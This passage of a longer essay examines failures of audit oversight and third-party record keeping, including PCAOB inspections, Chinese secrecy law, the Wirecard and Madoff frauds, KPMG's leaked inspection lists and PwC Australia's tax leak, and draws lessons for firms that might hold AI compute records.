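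The post's author suspects from the timing of the 2026 reports that the firms may have persuaded the PCAOB, or less probably the SEC, to strike out findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation about a secret process. In 2025 the PCAOB published all four reports together, along with a staff study that credited the firms with more work on site, better training and closer supervision. In 2026 it published no such study, and the reports had different dates, with two from May, PwC's from June and EY's from late July. The firms prefer another explanation. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5 percent was a "direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and staff.

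Some of the evidence favors the firms. The acting chairman reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new board took office. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a great deal, which is hard to explain as favoritism toward the four most powerful firms, though a regulator that had gone easier on every firm could explain it. But audit regulators around the world reported slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, and the Big Four's affiliates do much of the auditing in those countries too. Real improvement probably explains part of the fall, but outsiders can't tell how much because the draft findings are confidential.

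A regulator deciding whether to trust an accounting firm with compute records would look at its inspection results. But if the firm's deficiency rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year, the regulator could not tell whether the firm had become much better or its inspector much worse. Audit committees can ask their auditor for the draft findings, which the firm is free to share, but a foreign government relying on the same firm would need a written right to see them.

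### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers have compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't, because a deficiency rate doesn't show what audits would have been like without inspections.

Several governments barred American inspectors, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. He found no difference between the two groups of auditors before the PCAOB existed. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients adjusted their profits less. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

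Governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so something else about those countries could have caused the change. One of the measures, the survival warning, is also doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against PCAOB inspection findings and found that audits with a survival warning were more likely to be deficient. An auditor may issue the warning as a kind of disclaimer. Lamoreaux's other two measures don't have this problem, and they also suggest that audits improved.

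Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors believed audited profits more once inspections began. They used a measure called the earnings response coefficient, which is how strongly a share price reacts to a given surprise in profits:

three-day share price move, net of the market = coefficient × earnings surprise

The surprise is the gap between a company's reported profit and the profit analysts had forecast. Investors react less to a figure they distrust, so more trust should mean a larger coefficient. The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times between 2003 and 2006, and companies close their books in different months, so the researchers could see whether the coefficient rose when inspections reached a company's auditor. They compared 4,289 companies with American auditors to 579 foreign companies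 listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

The coefficient rose by almost 20 percent relative to the foreign group. For example, a surprise that would once have lifted a share price by 2 percent would now lift it by about 2.4 percent. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audits of internal controls, which suggests that the rest of the Act, introduced at about the same time, does not explain the rise. Nor was the effect concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most trust to win back. The coefficient also rose in a separate sample of 1,338 yearly results from clients of small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB had spread over three years.

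This is good evidence that investors thought audits had improved. Investors could be wrong, and Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefit against the cost. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study.

Other work is less favorable. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman compared the PCAOB's reports with the old peer reviews and concluded that companies did not treat the new reports as a useful guide to an auditor's quality. The peer reviews had faults, but unlike the PCAOB's reports, they gave each firm an overall verdict and published the weaknesses in its quality controls. Audit committees may take more notice now. In 2025 interviews with more than 250 audit committee chairs, summarized by Mondaq, many said they followed the trend in their auditor's deficiencies and compared it with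 other firms.

Researchers also disagree about whether the benefit reaches beyond the audits that inspectors might read. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined companies in 55 countries that had no US listing, so PCAOB inspectors had no reason to read their audits. Those audits still improved after inspectors first visited the auditor. But Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), as Gipper and colleagues describe their study, found that foreign auditors' work for US-listed clients improved relative to their work for other clients. Both findings could plausibly hold if auditors raised their general standard a little and took the most care where inspectors might look.

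Inspections have also driven some auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that these tended to be the weaker firms. Losing bad auditors is a benefit when plenty of others remain, but few firms can audit a multinational.

### Chinese secrecy law and the SEC's case

By 2022, only mainland China and Hong Kong still refused PCAOB inspections, citing national security and confidentiality, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. Hundreds of Chinese companies had raised money from American investors, and in most cases a Chinese affiliate of a large accounting network had signed off on their accounts. By registering with the PCAOB, those affiliates had accepted a duty to hand over their audit papers. But Chinese rules from 2009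 required papers from mainland audits to stay on the mainland unless officials approved sending them abroad. Anyone who sent papers abroad that touched on state secrets could go to prison.

The conflict escalated in 2011 over Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York. Deloitte's Shanghai firm resigned as its auditor, saying that it had found false bank records, and the SEC demanded the audit papers. The firm had reported the suspected fraud itself and had no obvious wish to protect Longtop, but it refused, saying that Chinese law prohibited it from handing over the papers.

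In December 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four and BDO for withholding audit papers on nine companies under investigation. Cameron Elliot, an SEC administrative judge, ruled against them in January 2014 and barred the Big Four affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months. He had little sympathy for their dilemma because they had registered in the United States knowing they might be unable to obey its law, and had earned fees there for years.

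The ban never took effect, because the firms appealed and then settled in February 2015 for $500,000 each. By then China's securities regulator had started to pass some papers to the SEC, and the settlement made this the normal route. The SEC would ask the Chinese regulator for papers, and the regulator would collect them from the firm and decide what to send. If the ban had gone ahead, many Chinese companies would have had no auditor, and American multinationals with large Chinese operations would have had trouble completing their own audits. This gave the SEC the same reason to settle that prosecutors had for sparing KPMG in 2005.

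A Hong Kong case suggests that the firms sometimes overstated how much Chinese law forbade. The local regulator wanted EY's audit papers on a mainland company that had applied to list there. EY's Hong Kong firm said its mainland affiliate held the papers and could not release them, although some turned out to be in Hong Kong. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to produce the papers, finding that Chinese law did not ban every transfer of such papers across the border.

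### The 2020 Act and the inspections of 2022

The SEC's settlement covered papers for particular investigations, but the PCAOB still could not carry out ordinary inspections. In 2020 the two countries' laws diverged further. In March a new Chinese securities law barred anyone from giving foreign regulators documents on securities business without permission. In April Luckin, a coffee chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded in December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

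The Act required American markets to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, as National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* explains. The Act imposed no new penalty on the auditor. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the SEC began to name the companies affected.

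China gave way in the summer of 2022, but first it reduced the number of companies whose audit papers it would have to share. On August 12, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities, which the two sides described differently. China's regulator said that the papers would pass through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB said that it alone would choose the firms and audits to inspect, and that its inspectors would see complete papers and could keep what they needed, as TMTPost reported.

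More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, according to CFO Dive. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, KPMG's mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On December 15 the board decided that it had received full access and withdrew its finding from the previous year. In a statement that Caproasia reprinted, Erica Williams, then the board's chair, credited the threat of delisting and warned that the decision was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms. Later that month Congress shortened the delisting deadline from three years to two.

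The PCAOB's *All International Updates* dates the first inspection reports to May 10, 2023. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Eight audits are a small sample, and Williams said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. Still, American investors had relied on these firms for years without PCAOB inspections. In November the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. Most of that came from PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms, where more than 1,000 people had shared answers to training tests.

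In 2026 the arrangement depends on both governments still wanting it. The PCAOB can reverse its decision whenever China obstructs an inspection, and Chinese companies would then have two years before American markets stopped trading their shares. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of whether the audits of companies covered by the Act were good enough. With a smaller budget and talk of further staff cuts, the board could also lose much of the practical value of its access without China withdrawing anything. The board completed 66 auditing cases against foreign firms from 2022 to 2025, about half of its total under Williams, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). It completed 33 auditing cases against all firms in 2025, only five of them after she left in July.

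### When one state orders release and another forbids it

A record keeper in this position breaks one country's law whatever it does. The Chinese firms obeyed the government that could imprison their staff and close their offices, and risked a fine from the other. An accounting firm that held training logs in China, or in any country with a similar law, would very likely do the same. Even a carefully written contract with a foreign regulator would not change that.

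The United States made little progress while it threatened the auditors, because carrying out the threat would have hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong. It succeeded when it threatened to delist companies that the Chinese government wanted to keep listed. It could probably apply similar pressure to get compute records, by making the supply of chips depend on access to the records. Validated data centers already accept a version of this arrangement by keeping inventory logs for BIS. The pressure would weaken as a country learned to make its own chips, just as the threat of delisting meant little to PetroChina, which could raise money at home.

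The pressure eventually worked, but eleven years passed between the demand for Longtop's papers and the first full inspections, long enough for more than forty consecutive 90-day training runs. A treaty partner that suspected an undeclared run could not wait for two governments to negotiate over the logs. Before any run began, the two sides would have to agree on terms for releasing logs and arrange to keep a second copy in a country that neither controlled.

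Keeping a copy of the records abroad would help only if the developer's government let the copy leave the country, which China's 2009 rules were meant to prevent for audit papers. The United States has spent years trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and it would almost certainly not let a Chinese inspector read an American developer's training logs or take away its saved model states. Each government would have to let the other carry out the kind of inspection that China resisted for almost twenty years, on records that matter more to its security than a company's sales figures.

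## Wirecard and Madoff: checking what a third party says it holds

An inspector who obtains an auditor's papers can see what evidence the auditor relied on, but often can't tell whether that evidence was genuine. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the auditor relied on letters from a trustee as evidence of €1.9 billion in cash that did not exist. Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, wrote the evidence himself. Directly asking the institution that supposedly held the assets would probably have exposed either fraud years earlier.

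### Why Wirecard's cash sat with a trustee

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence, it said it passed customers to three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which handled the payments and owed Wirecard most of the fees. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunds and fines. As security for that promise, the fees owed to Wirecard supposedly went into escrow accounts, which Citadelle, a trustee in Singapore, held on Wirecard's behalf.

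The escrow arrangement explained why such a profitable business produced so little spendable cash. From 2016 to 2018 the partners supposedly paid about €1 billion into escrow and only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, according to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020). Each quarter the trustee sent a letter stating the balance but listing no payments, and Wirecard's accountants entered the new total as a single sum.

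Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has told a Munich court that the company's figures were "synthetic fictions" (finanzen.at, *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*, 2026). The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the trial had produced no sign that the partner business ever existed (finanzen.at, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026).

### What EY accepted

EY audited Wirecard for a decade. From 2016 to 2018 it did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money, to confirm the balances. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at another firm told the newspaper that confirming bank balances independently was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

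An EY auditor named Orth told German lawmakers that relying on the trustees was in line with auditing rules, as Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports. The trustee was legally a separate party, so its letters were outside evidence of a kind. But it claimed to keep the money at a bank, and only the bank could confirm that. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* says that Martin Wambach, the German parliament's special investigator, searched 90 gigabytes of EY's data and found that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' spoken assurances on key questions.

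A letter from EY to OCBC would have settled whether the escrow accounts existed. The bank later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there, as Fortune (2020) reported. The bank would probably have needed the trustee's permission to answer EY, but a refusal from the trustee would have been a warning.

EY came close to finding the problem in 2016. Citadelle's first reply about €150 million in escrow evidently did not confirm the money. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, said a second confirmation would follow because Citadelle always used "two departments". It arrived the same day, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Bellenhaus testified that in later years he made false bank statements and balance letters himself, inside Wirecard, and had them passed to Citadelle, which sent them to EY,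 so EY received them from outside the company, as an auditor would want.

### KPMG's special audit

The Financial Times published a series of articles questioning Wirecard's profits, and in October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG wanted to trace the money to its origin, so it asked for the bank statements behind the trustee's letters, but it never got those for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard said Citadelle had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered. A law firm had taken over as trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines.

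| Evidence for the cash | Who supplied it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly balance letters, 2016–2018 | The first trustee | Any word from the bank |
| Philippine account statements, early 2020 | Received as electronic copies | Any mention of Wirecard |
| A spoken assurance, March 4, 2020 | An employee at a bank branch | A reply from the department that handles such inquiries |
| Bank confirmations dated March 16 and 17, 2020 | Scans passed on by EY | The same reply, sent directly to KPMG |

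KPMG's investigators visited the banks, where a branch employee told them that the money belonged to Wirecard. They still insisted on written confirmation from each bank's responsible department. That was wise, because a fraudster can bribe or impersonate one employee more easily than a head office. Wirecard said the pandemic had delayed the replies. Von Erffa later admitted forging papers that KPMG had requested about a €50 million payment from an escrow account, but he denied taking part in the wider fraud (The Irish Times, *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents*, 2022).

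In its report of April 27, 2020, KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed. The next morning Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company claimed that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. Wirecard's shares fell 26 percent on the day the report came out.

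In June EY finally refused to sign Wirecard's accounts. According to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed on June 18 that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion and that some confirmations appeared to be false. On June 22 Wirecard's managers said the money probably did not exist, and the company filed for insolvency that week.

KPMG's special audit took six months and did not prove the fraud, but KPMG refused to accept the trustee's word in place of the bank's and told the supervisory board that the evidence was missing. KPMG also had a different job from EY. The board had hired it to test specific accusations, not to approve another year's accounts, so it could report that the evidence fell short without contradicting any opinion it had signed.

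### What the regulator and the courts have decided

Germany's audit regulator, APAS (2023), fined EY €500,000 and individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It also barred EY for two years from taking on listed companies and other public-interest entities as new audit clients, but let it keep its existing clients. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), APAS made no formal finding on whether EY had acted deliberately or carelessly.

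That question matters a great deal to Wirecard's shareholders because EY is solvent, while Wirecard's former executives probably have little left to pay. Thousands of investors hoped to settle EY's liability in a model case, a German procedure that decides questions common to many lawsuits. In *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), the BayObLG, Bavaria's highest civil court, ruled that claims against the auditor did not belong in that procedure. The law covered false information given to the market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts, including EY's opinion.

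Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2026, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Wirecard-Skandal*. Investors can still sue EY separately, but the claimants' lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, write in *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) that the court indicated EY is liable only if it caused harm intentionally and immorally. They say they can meet this standard, which is much higher than negligence.

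Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who now represents the company, has had more success. He asked EY, Wirecard's auditor, for its audit papers in September 2020, and the Federal Court of Justice largely granted his claim more than five years later, in December 2025, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*.

The Munich court plans to give its verdict in the criminal case against former chief executive Markus Braun, Bellenhaus and von Erffa on January 14, 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun says others deceived him. The court has seen sham contracts and forged account balances, but no document presented so far proves his role beyond doubt.

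### Madoff wrote his own statements

Madoff put his clients' money in a bank account and used it to pay other clients who wanted to withdraw. The clients thought he was buying shares for them. His staff looked up past share prices, chose trades that would have produced steady gains, and printed statements showing those trades. When he confessed in December 2008, the latest statements showed almost $65 billion. Clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in.

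Most investment advisers keep their clients' shares at a separate bank or broker, which sends the clients its own statements. A client can compare these with what the adviser reports. Madoff's firm was both adviser and broker, so his clients' only statements came from the firm.

Madoff's auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a firm with one active accountant in a suburban office. It told the AICPA that it did no audits, so it escaped peer review. The SEC had also let auditors of privately owned brokers postpone registering with the PCAOB. David Friehling pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted that he had not properly audited Madoff's firm, but said he had not known about the fraud.

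A letter to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central institution that records who holds most American shares, would have been a more useful safeguard against Madoff's fraud than a larger auditor. A larger auditor would have had more staff and more to lose, but EY had both at Wirecard. The SEC also failed to check with DTC. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business without verifying his trades through an independent party. On one date the inspector general examined, statements for a single client fund showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies, while Madoff's whole account at DTC held less than $18 million of them.

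### The SEC's 2009 custody rule

Before 2009, an adviser could generally avoid surprise examinations if a bank or broker sent the clients statements at least every quarter. Madoff's own brokerage could meet that condition. In December 2009 the SEC tightened the rule, which applies to registered advisers with "custody", meaning they hold clients' assets or can withdraw them.

| Arrangement | Surprise examination | Accountant |
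|---|---|---|
| A separate bank or broker holds the assets, and the adviser can withdraw only its fees | Not required | None |
| A separate bank or broker holds the assets, but the adviser can withdraw them for other purposes | Every year | Any independent public accountant |
| The adviser holds the assets, or a related company that does not operate independently does | Every year, plus a yearly report on the holder's controls | One registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspections |
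| The assets belong to a fund that has a yearly audit and sends investors the accounts on time | The audit takes its place | One registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspections |

The accountant chooses the date, gives the adviser no warning and varies the timing from year to year. The accountant then asks the bank or broker what it holds and compares the answer with the adviser's books. The accountant also writes to a sample of clients to ask whether the holdings, deposits and withdrawals in those books are right. Suppose an adviser's books show 10,000 shares for a client. If the bank reports 6,000, either the books are wrong or someone has taken 4,000 shares. If the bank reports 10,000 but the client says she bought 12,000, the adviser may have sold some without telling her.

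When the adviser or a related company holds the assets itself, its own word is weak evidence that they exist. The yearly report on controls must therefore include a check against the records of a custodian outside the group, such as DTC. Friehling could not have signed that report because he was not registered with the PCAOB, and an honest accountant who made the check would have found almost none of the shares.

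The rule also requires the accountant to report directly to the SEC in some cases, which auditors of company accounts seldom have to do. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. An accountant who resigns or is dismissed must file a statement explaining why, which makes it harder for an adviser to replace an awkward examiner quietly. But the adviser still chooses and pays the accountant, and the PCAOB inspects the accountant's audits of listed companies and brokers, not the surprise examinations.

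### How well the rule works

There is little direct evidence that the rule prevents theft, partly because thefts it deters leave no record. There is more evidence about compliance. In 2013 SEC examiners reported custody problems in over 140 recent examinations, about a third of those that had found significant deficiencies. Some advisers did not realise that they had custody. Some "surprise" examinations took place at the same time each year, which would give a dishonest adviser time to borrow assets to cover the missing ones.

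Cost is the main argument against extending the rule. The GAO reported in 2013 that the advisers it interviewed had paid between $3,500 and $31,000 for a surprise examination and between $25,000 and $500,000 for a report on controls. The lower figures are modest for a firm managing hundreds of millions of dollars, but they could be a burden for a small adviser whose only power over client money is to deduct fees. The SEC originally proposed surprise examinations for those advisers too, but dropped the idea after they objected.

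A fraud at Peregrine, an American futures broker, is better evidence that the method of confirmation matters, though a different regulator's rules applied. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, forged bank statements for almost twenty years. Examiners wrote to the bank at a post office box he had given them as its address, and he sent back the replies himself. In 2012 the examiners switched to an electronic system that reached banks directly. The fraud collapsed within days, with more than $200 million of customers' money missing.

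At Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that failed in 2003, the auditors had likewise accepted a forged bank letter confirming an account of almost €4 billion. Auditors at both companies asked a bank for confirmation, but the check failed because the company could control the reply. An accountant therefore has to find the bank's address independently and receive the answer without the client's help.

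Even a sound confirmation is a weak test of whether records are complete. A surprise examination starts from the adviser's list of clients, and an adviser who took a client's money without recording it could leave that client off the list.

### A faithful record of something false

KPMG found that the escrow balances in Wirecard's books matched those in the trustee's letters. It also compared more than 200 million payment records for December 2019 with the partners' statements, and the totals differed by no more than 0.017 percent. Yet the business these records described apparently never existed, and the trustee's figures, which Wirecard's accountants had copied accurately, were false. Madoff's clients could likewise have kept every statement he sent them for decades without owning any shares. Careful storage shows that nobody has changed a record since it arrived, but only evidence from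 someone the author does not control can show that the record was true to begin with.

A firm that receives a list of 10,000 chips from their owner is in much the same position as someone holding the trustee's letters. If it keeps the list safe, it can prove what the owner claimed on a given day, which is useful if the owner later claims something different. To check that the chips exist and that the list includes all of them, the firm would need a physical inspection and sales records sent directly by the chipmaker.

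## Confidential records misused by KPMG, PwC Australia and AC-Treuhand

An accounting firm could check every entry in a training-run record and still misuse it. Whoever holds the record has information that a developer's rivals would pay for, and that the developer would perhaps pay to keep from a regulator. KPMG and PwC Australia obtained confidential information from public bodies and used it to help themselves and their clients. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, guarded its clients' records so closely that the authorities learned of them only after a client confessed.

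### How the inspection lists reached KPMG

KPMG wanted the PCAOB's confidential list of planned inspections because its recent inspection results had been poor. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed for 2013 (46 percent), up from 34 percent a year earlier, and the SEC's accounting staff had criticised the firm for these results. KPMG admitted its misconduct in the SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

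KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before he left the board in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the topics inspectors would cover and the criteria they used to choose audits. On his first day at KPMG he had lunch with David Middendorf, who ran the national office responsible for audit quality. Sweet later testified that Middendorf asked whether the board planned to inspect a particular bank's audit, and told him the next day to remember who paid him. Within about two weeks Thomas Whittle, the partner who dealt with PCAOB inspections, had the whole list. He forwarded it to Middendorf with the note "We will not be broadcasting this." At that point the board had told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list.

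Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspections leader, sent him a confidential document and told him that the board had cancelled an inspection. She joined KPMG too that August, and then became its link to Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspections leader, who was angry that the board had passed him over for promotion.

| Year | How the list arrived | State of the audit papers | What KPMG did |
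|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sweet brought it from the PCAOB | KPMG had locked all but two sets | Prepared audit teams for inspectors' questions |
| 2016 | Wada read 13 clients' names to Holder by telephone | Opinions signed, but papers still open to editing | Reviewed and revised the papers for seven banks |
| 2017 | Wada gave Holder an early list in January and 47 names in February | Audits still under way | Warned some partners and put extra staff on two audits |

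Wada was inspecting a different audit firm in 2016, so he evidently had access to a list he didn't need for his work. The board could have stopped that leak by letting only the KPMG inspection team see the KPMG list.

### Editing the papers before the inspectors came

The 2016 list arrived after KPMG had signed its opinions on the banks' accounts but before the 45-day deadline for completing the audit files. Those 45 days were meant for filing and tidying, and the teams should already have done all the testing. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, had Sweet and others search the papers for weaknesses that inspectors might criticise. To disguise the reason, Britt told the partners on 35 banking audits that the review was a routine part of a monitoring program. The reviewers proposed changes and the audit teams decided which to make, so many of the people who edited the files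 probably did not know about the stolen list.

The leaked list greatly improved KPMG's inspection results. Inspectors had often faulted the way KPMG audited banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they made no general criticism of that work and cited two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as unusually good. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB instead inspected the firm's audits of ten other banks and found that it had audited the allowances inadequately at six of them. Whittle had worried that if KPMG could not get the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain why.

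KPMG partners also used the information Sweet had taken as they would any other research. The firm gave the board's selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict future inspections. Sweet sent a colleague the board's criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, because the colleague was bidding to audit a different Spanish bank.

When the 2017 list arrived, Middendorf called it "too good not to use". The audits on it were still under way, so the firm had more time to improve the papers. But Sweet's warning made one partner suspect that KPMG had confidential PCAOB information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone changed the papers.

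The same SEC order covers a second kind of cheating, in which KPMG auditors shared answers to the firm's training exams. Some edited the web link to an exam to lower its pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. Twenty-eight people did this at least four times. Some of the shared answers were for exams on training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit. Nobody reported the answer-sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before KPMG began to investigate, which makes it harder to blame the inspection leak on a few ambitious people in one office.

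### A $50 million penalty and no convictions

KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in June 2019 and accepted a censure. It had to give its auditors at least 12 hours of ethics training a year and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. KPMG paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's approval, and the two could not do other business together for two years afterwards. The firm also began locking its electronic audit papers within two business days of signing an opinion.

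In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free during their appeals.

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so the appeals depended on whether a list of planned inspections is property. The trial judge had reasoned that it was, because the PCAOB had spent time and money making it. Two later rulings undermined that reasoning. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of officials who had closed traffic lanes at a bridge to punish a local mayor, because they had abused their power to regulate traffic but had not been trying to take the state's property. *United States v. Blaszczak* involved leaks from the agency that runs Medicare. According to Akin Gump's *Blaszczak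 II*, prosecutors conceded, on instructions from Washington, that the agency's plans for payment rates were not property, and the appeals court agreed in December 2022.

In July 2023 the prosecutors conceded the KPMG case as well. In a statement attached to the Second Circuit's motion form, the *Motion Information Statement*, they accepted that the inspection lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". That December the court granted their request to send the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Jarvis (2024), in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*, reports that a judge then set aside convictions and guilty pleas. Those cleared included Holder, Britt, Sweet and Whittle, who had all pleaded guilty. The judge also vacated Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although the ruling on property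 did not require it, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

The firm's penalty did not depend on any of this, because the SEC had charged KPMG with breaking professional ethics rules rather than with taking property. But none of the people involved was left with a conviction.

The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a newspaper's unpublished business information was its property, and a developer's training log would probably count as property by the same reasoning. A regulator's list of data centers to inspect next month probably would not, even though it would be more useful to a smuggler. Congress could close this gap by making it a specific crime to leak or use such a list.

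### PwC Australia and the Treasury's tax plans

From 2013 the Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, who led PwC Australia's international tax work, about new laws to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. Collins advised such companies, so he could tell officials how the companies would respond. He signed confidentiality agreements with the Treasury because the same companies would have wanted to know about the laws in advance.

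One of the plans became the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, which targeted large companies that sold to Australians but recorded the revenue in countries with lower taxes. It took effect on January 1, 2016. Collins passed details of the government's thinking to colleagues in Australia and abroad, and PwC offered American companies ways to restructure before the law applied to them. According to an internal email from early 2016, the first stage of this work involved 14 clients and about A$2.5 million in fees, and much of its success was due to the accuracy of Collins's information.

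The tax office noticed in 2016 that several multinationals had restructured suspiciously quickly. It demanded documents from PwC, which claimed legal privilege over many of them. The tax office raised the matter with the federal police in 2018, but they did not pursue it then. In 2020 it referred the case to the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers. Throughout this time, the tax office believed that the law protecting taxpayers' information prevented it from telling the Treasury, the victim of the leak, what it had found.

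In late 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff and manage conflicts of interest properly, but did not fine the firm. Senators asked to see the evidence, and in May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's emails, with many names blacked out. The emails showed that dozens of people at the firm had sent or received messages connected with the leak.

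Tom Seymour, the chief executive, stepped down within a week after acknowledging that he had received some of the emails. The Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation, and in July PwC removed eight partners. By then government departments were so reluctant to hire the firm that it sold its government consulting business to the private equity firm Allegro for A$1. The business, which had brought in about a fifth of PwC's revenue, now operates as Scyne Advisory.

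In September 2023, a review that PwC commissioned from the businessman Ziggy Switkowski found that the firm had put growth ahead of its stated values and that too few people challenged its leaders. PwC's global network hired the law firm Linklaters to look at its offices outside Australia. The network announced that six people in those offices should have asked whether the information was confidential, but it would not give the Senate the full report. In March 2024, the Senate committee accused PwC of continuing to cover up what had happened. Parliament changed the secrecy law that year so that the tax office can warn the Treasury about such breaches. In 2025, the Department of Finance allowed PwC to bid for federal contracts again.

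PwC Australia lost a fifth of its revenue over A$2.5 million in fees, a punishment consistent with the reputation argument and far larger than anything the regulator imposed. But the loss came seven years after the leak, and only because the emails were published. Until then, PwC had kept both the fees and its government clients.

### AC-Treuhand, the cartel's record keeper

Organic peroxides are chemicals used to make plastic and rubber. From 1971 to 1999 the main European producers secretly agreed on prices and market shares. The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) called this the longest-lasting cartel the Commission had ever uncovered. A cartel like this needs someone to track each member's sales. If three producers agree to take 45, 30 and 25 percent of the market and then sell 4,600, 3,100 and 2,300 tonnes in a year, the third has fallen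 two percentage points short of its quota, and the other two owe it customers or money. None of them would trust a rival to do this calculation, because each gains by understating its own sales.

The producers therefore paid an outsider. AC-Treuhand took over the work at the end of 1993 from Fides, a Swiss trust company whose association-management business it had bought. The Court of First Instance's *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008) sets out the tasks that the firm admitted:

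- It kept two producers' original copies of the written cartel agreements in its safe, one of them until 2001 or 2002.
- It calculated how far each producer had strayed from its quota, until 1995 or 1996.
- It collected sales figures from the producers, had another company audit them, and compiled market statistics.
- It booked rooms for meetings in Zurich and repaid the participants' travel costs.

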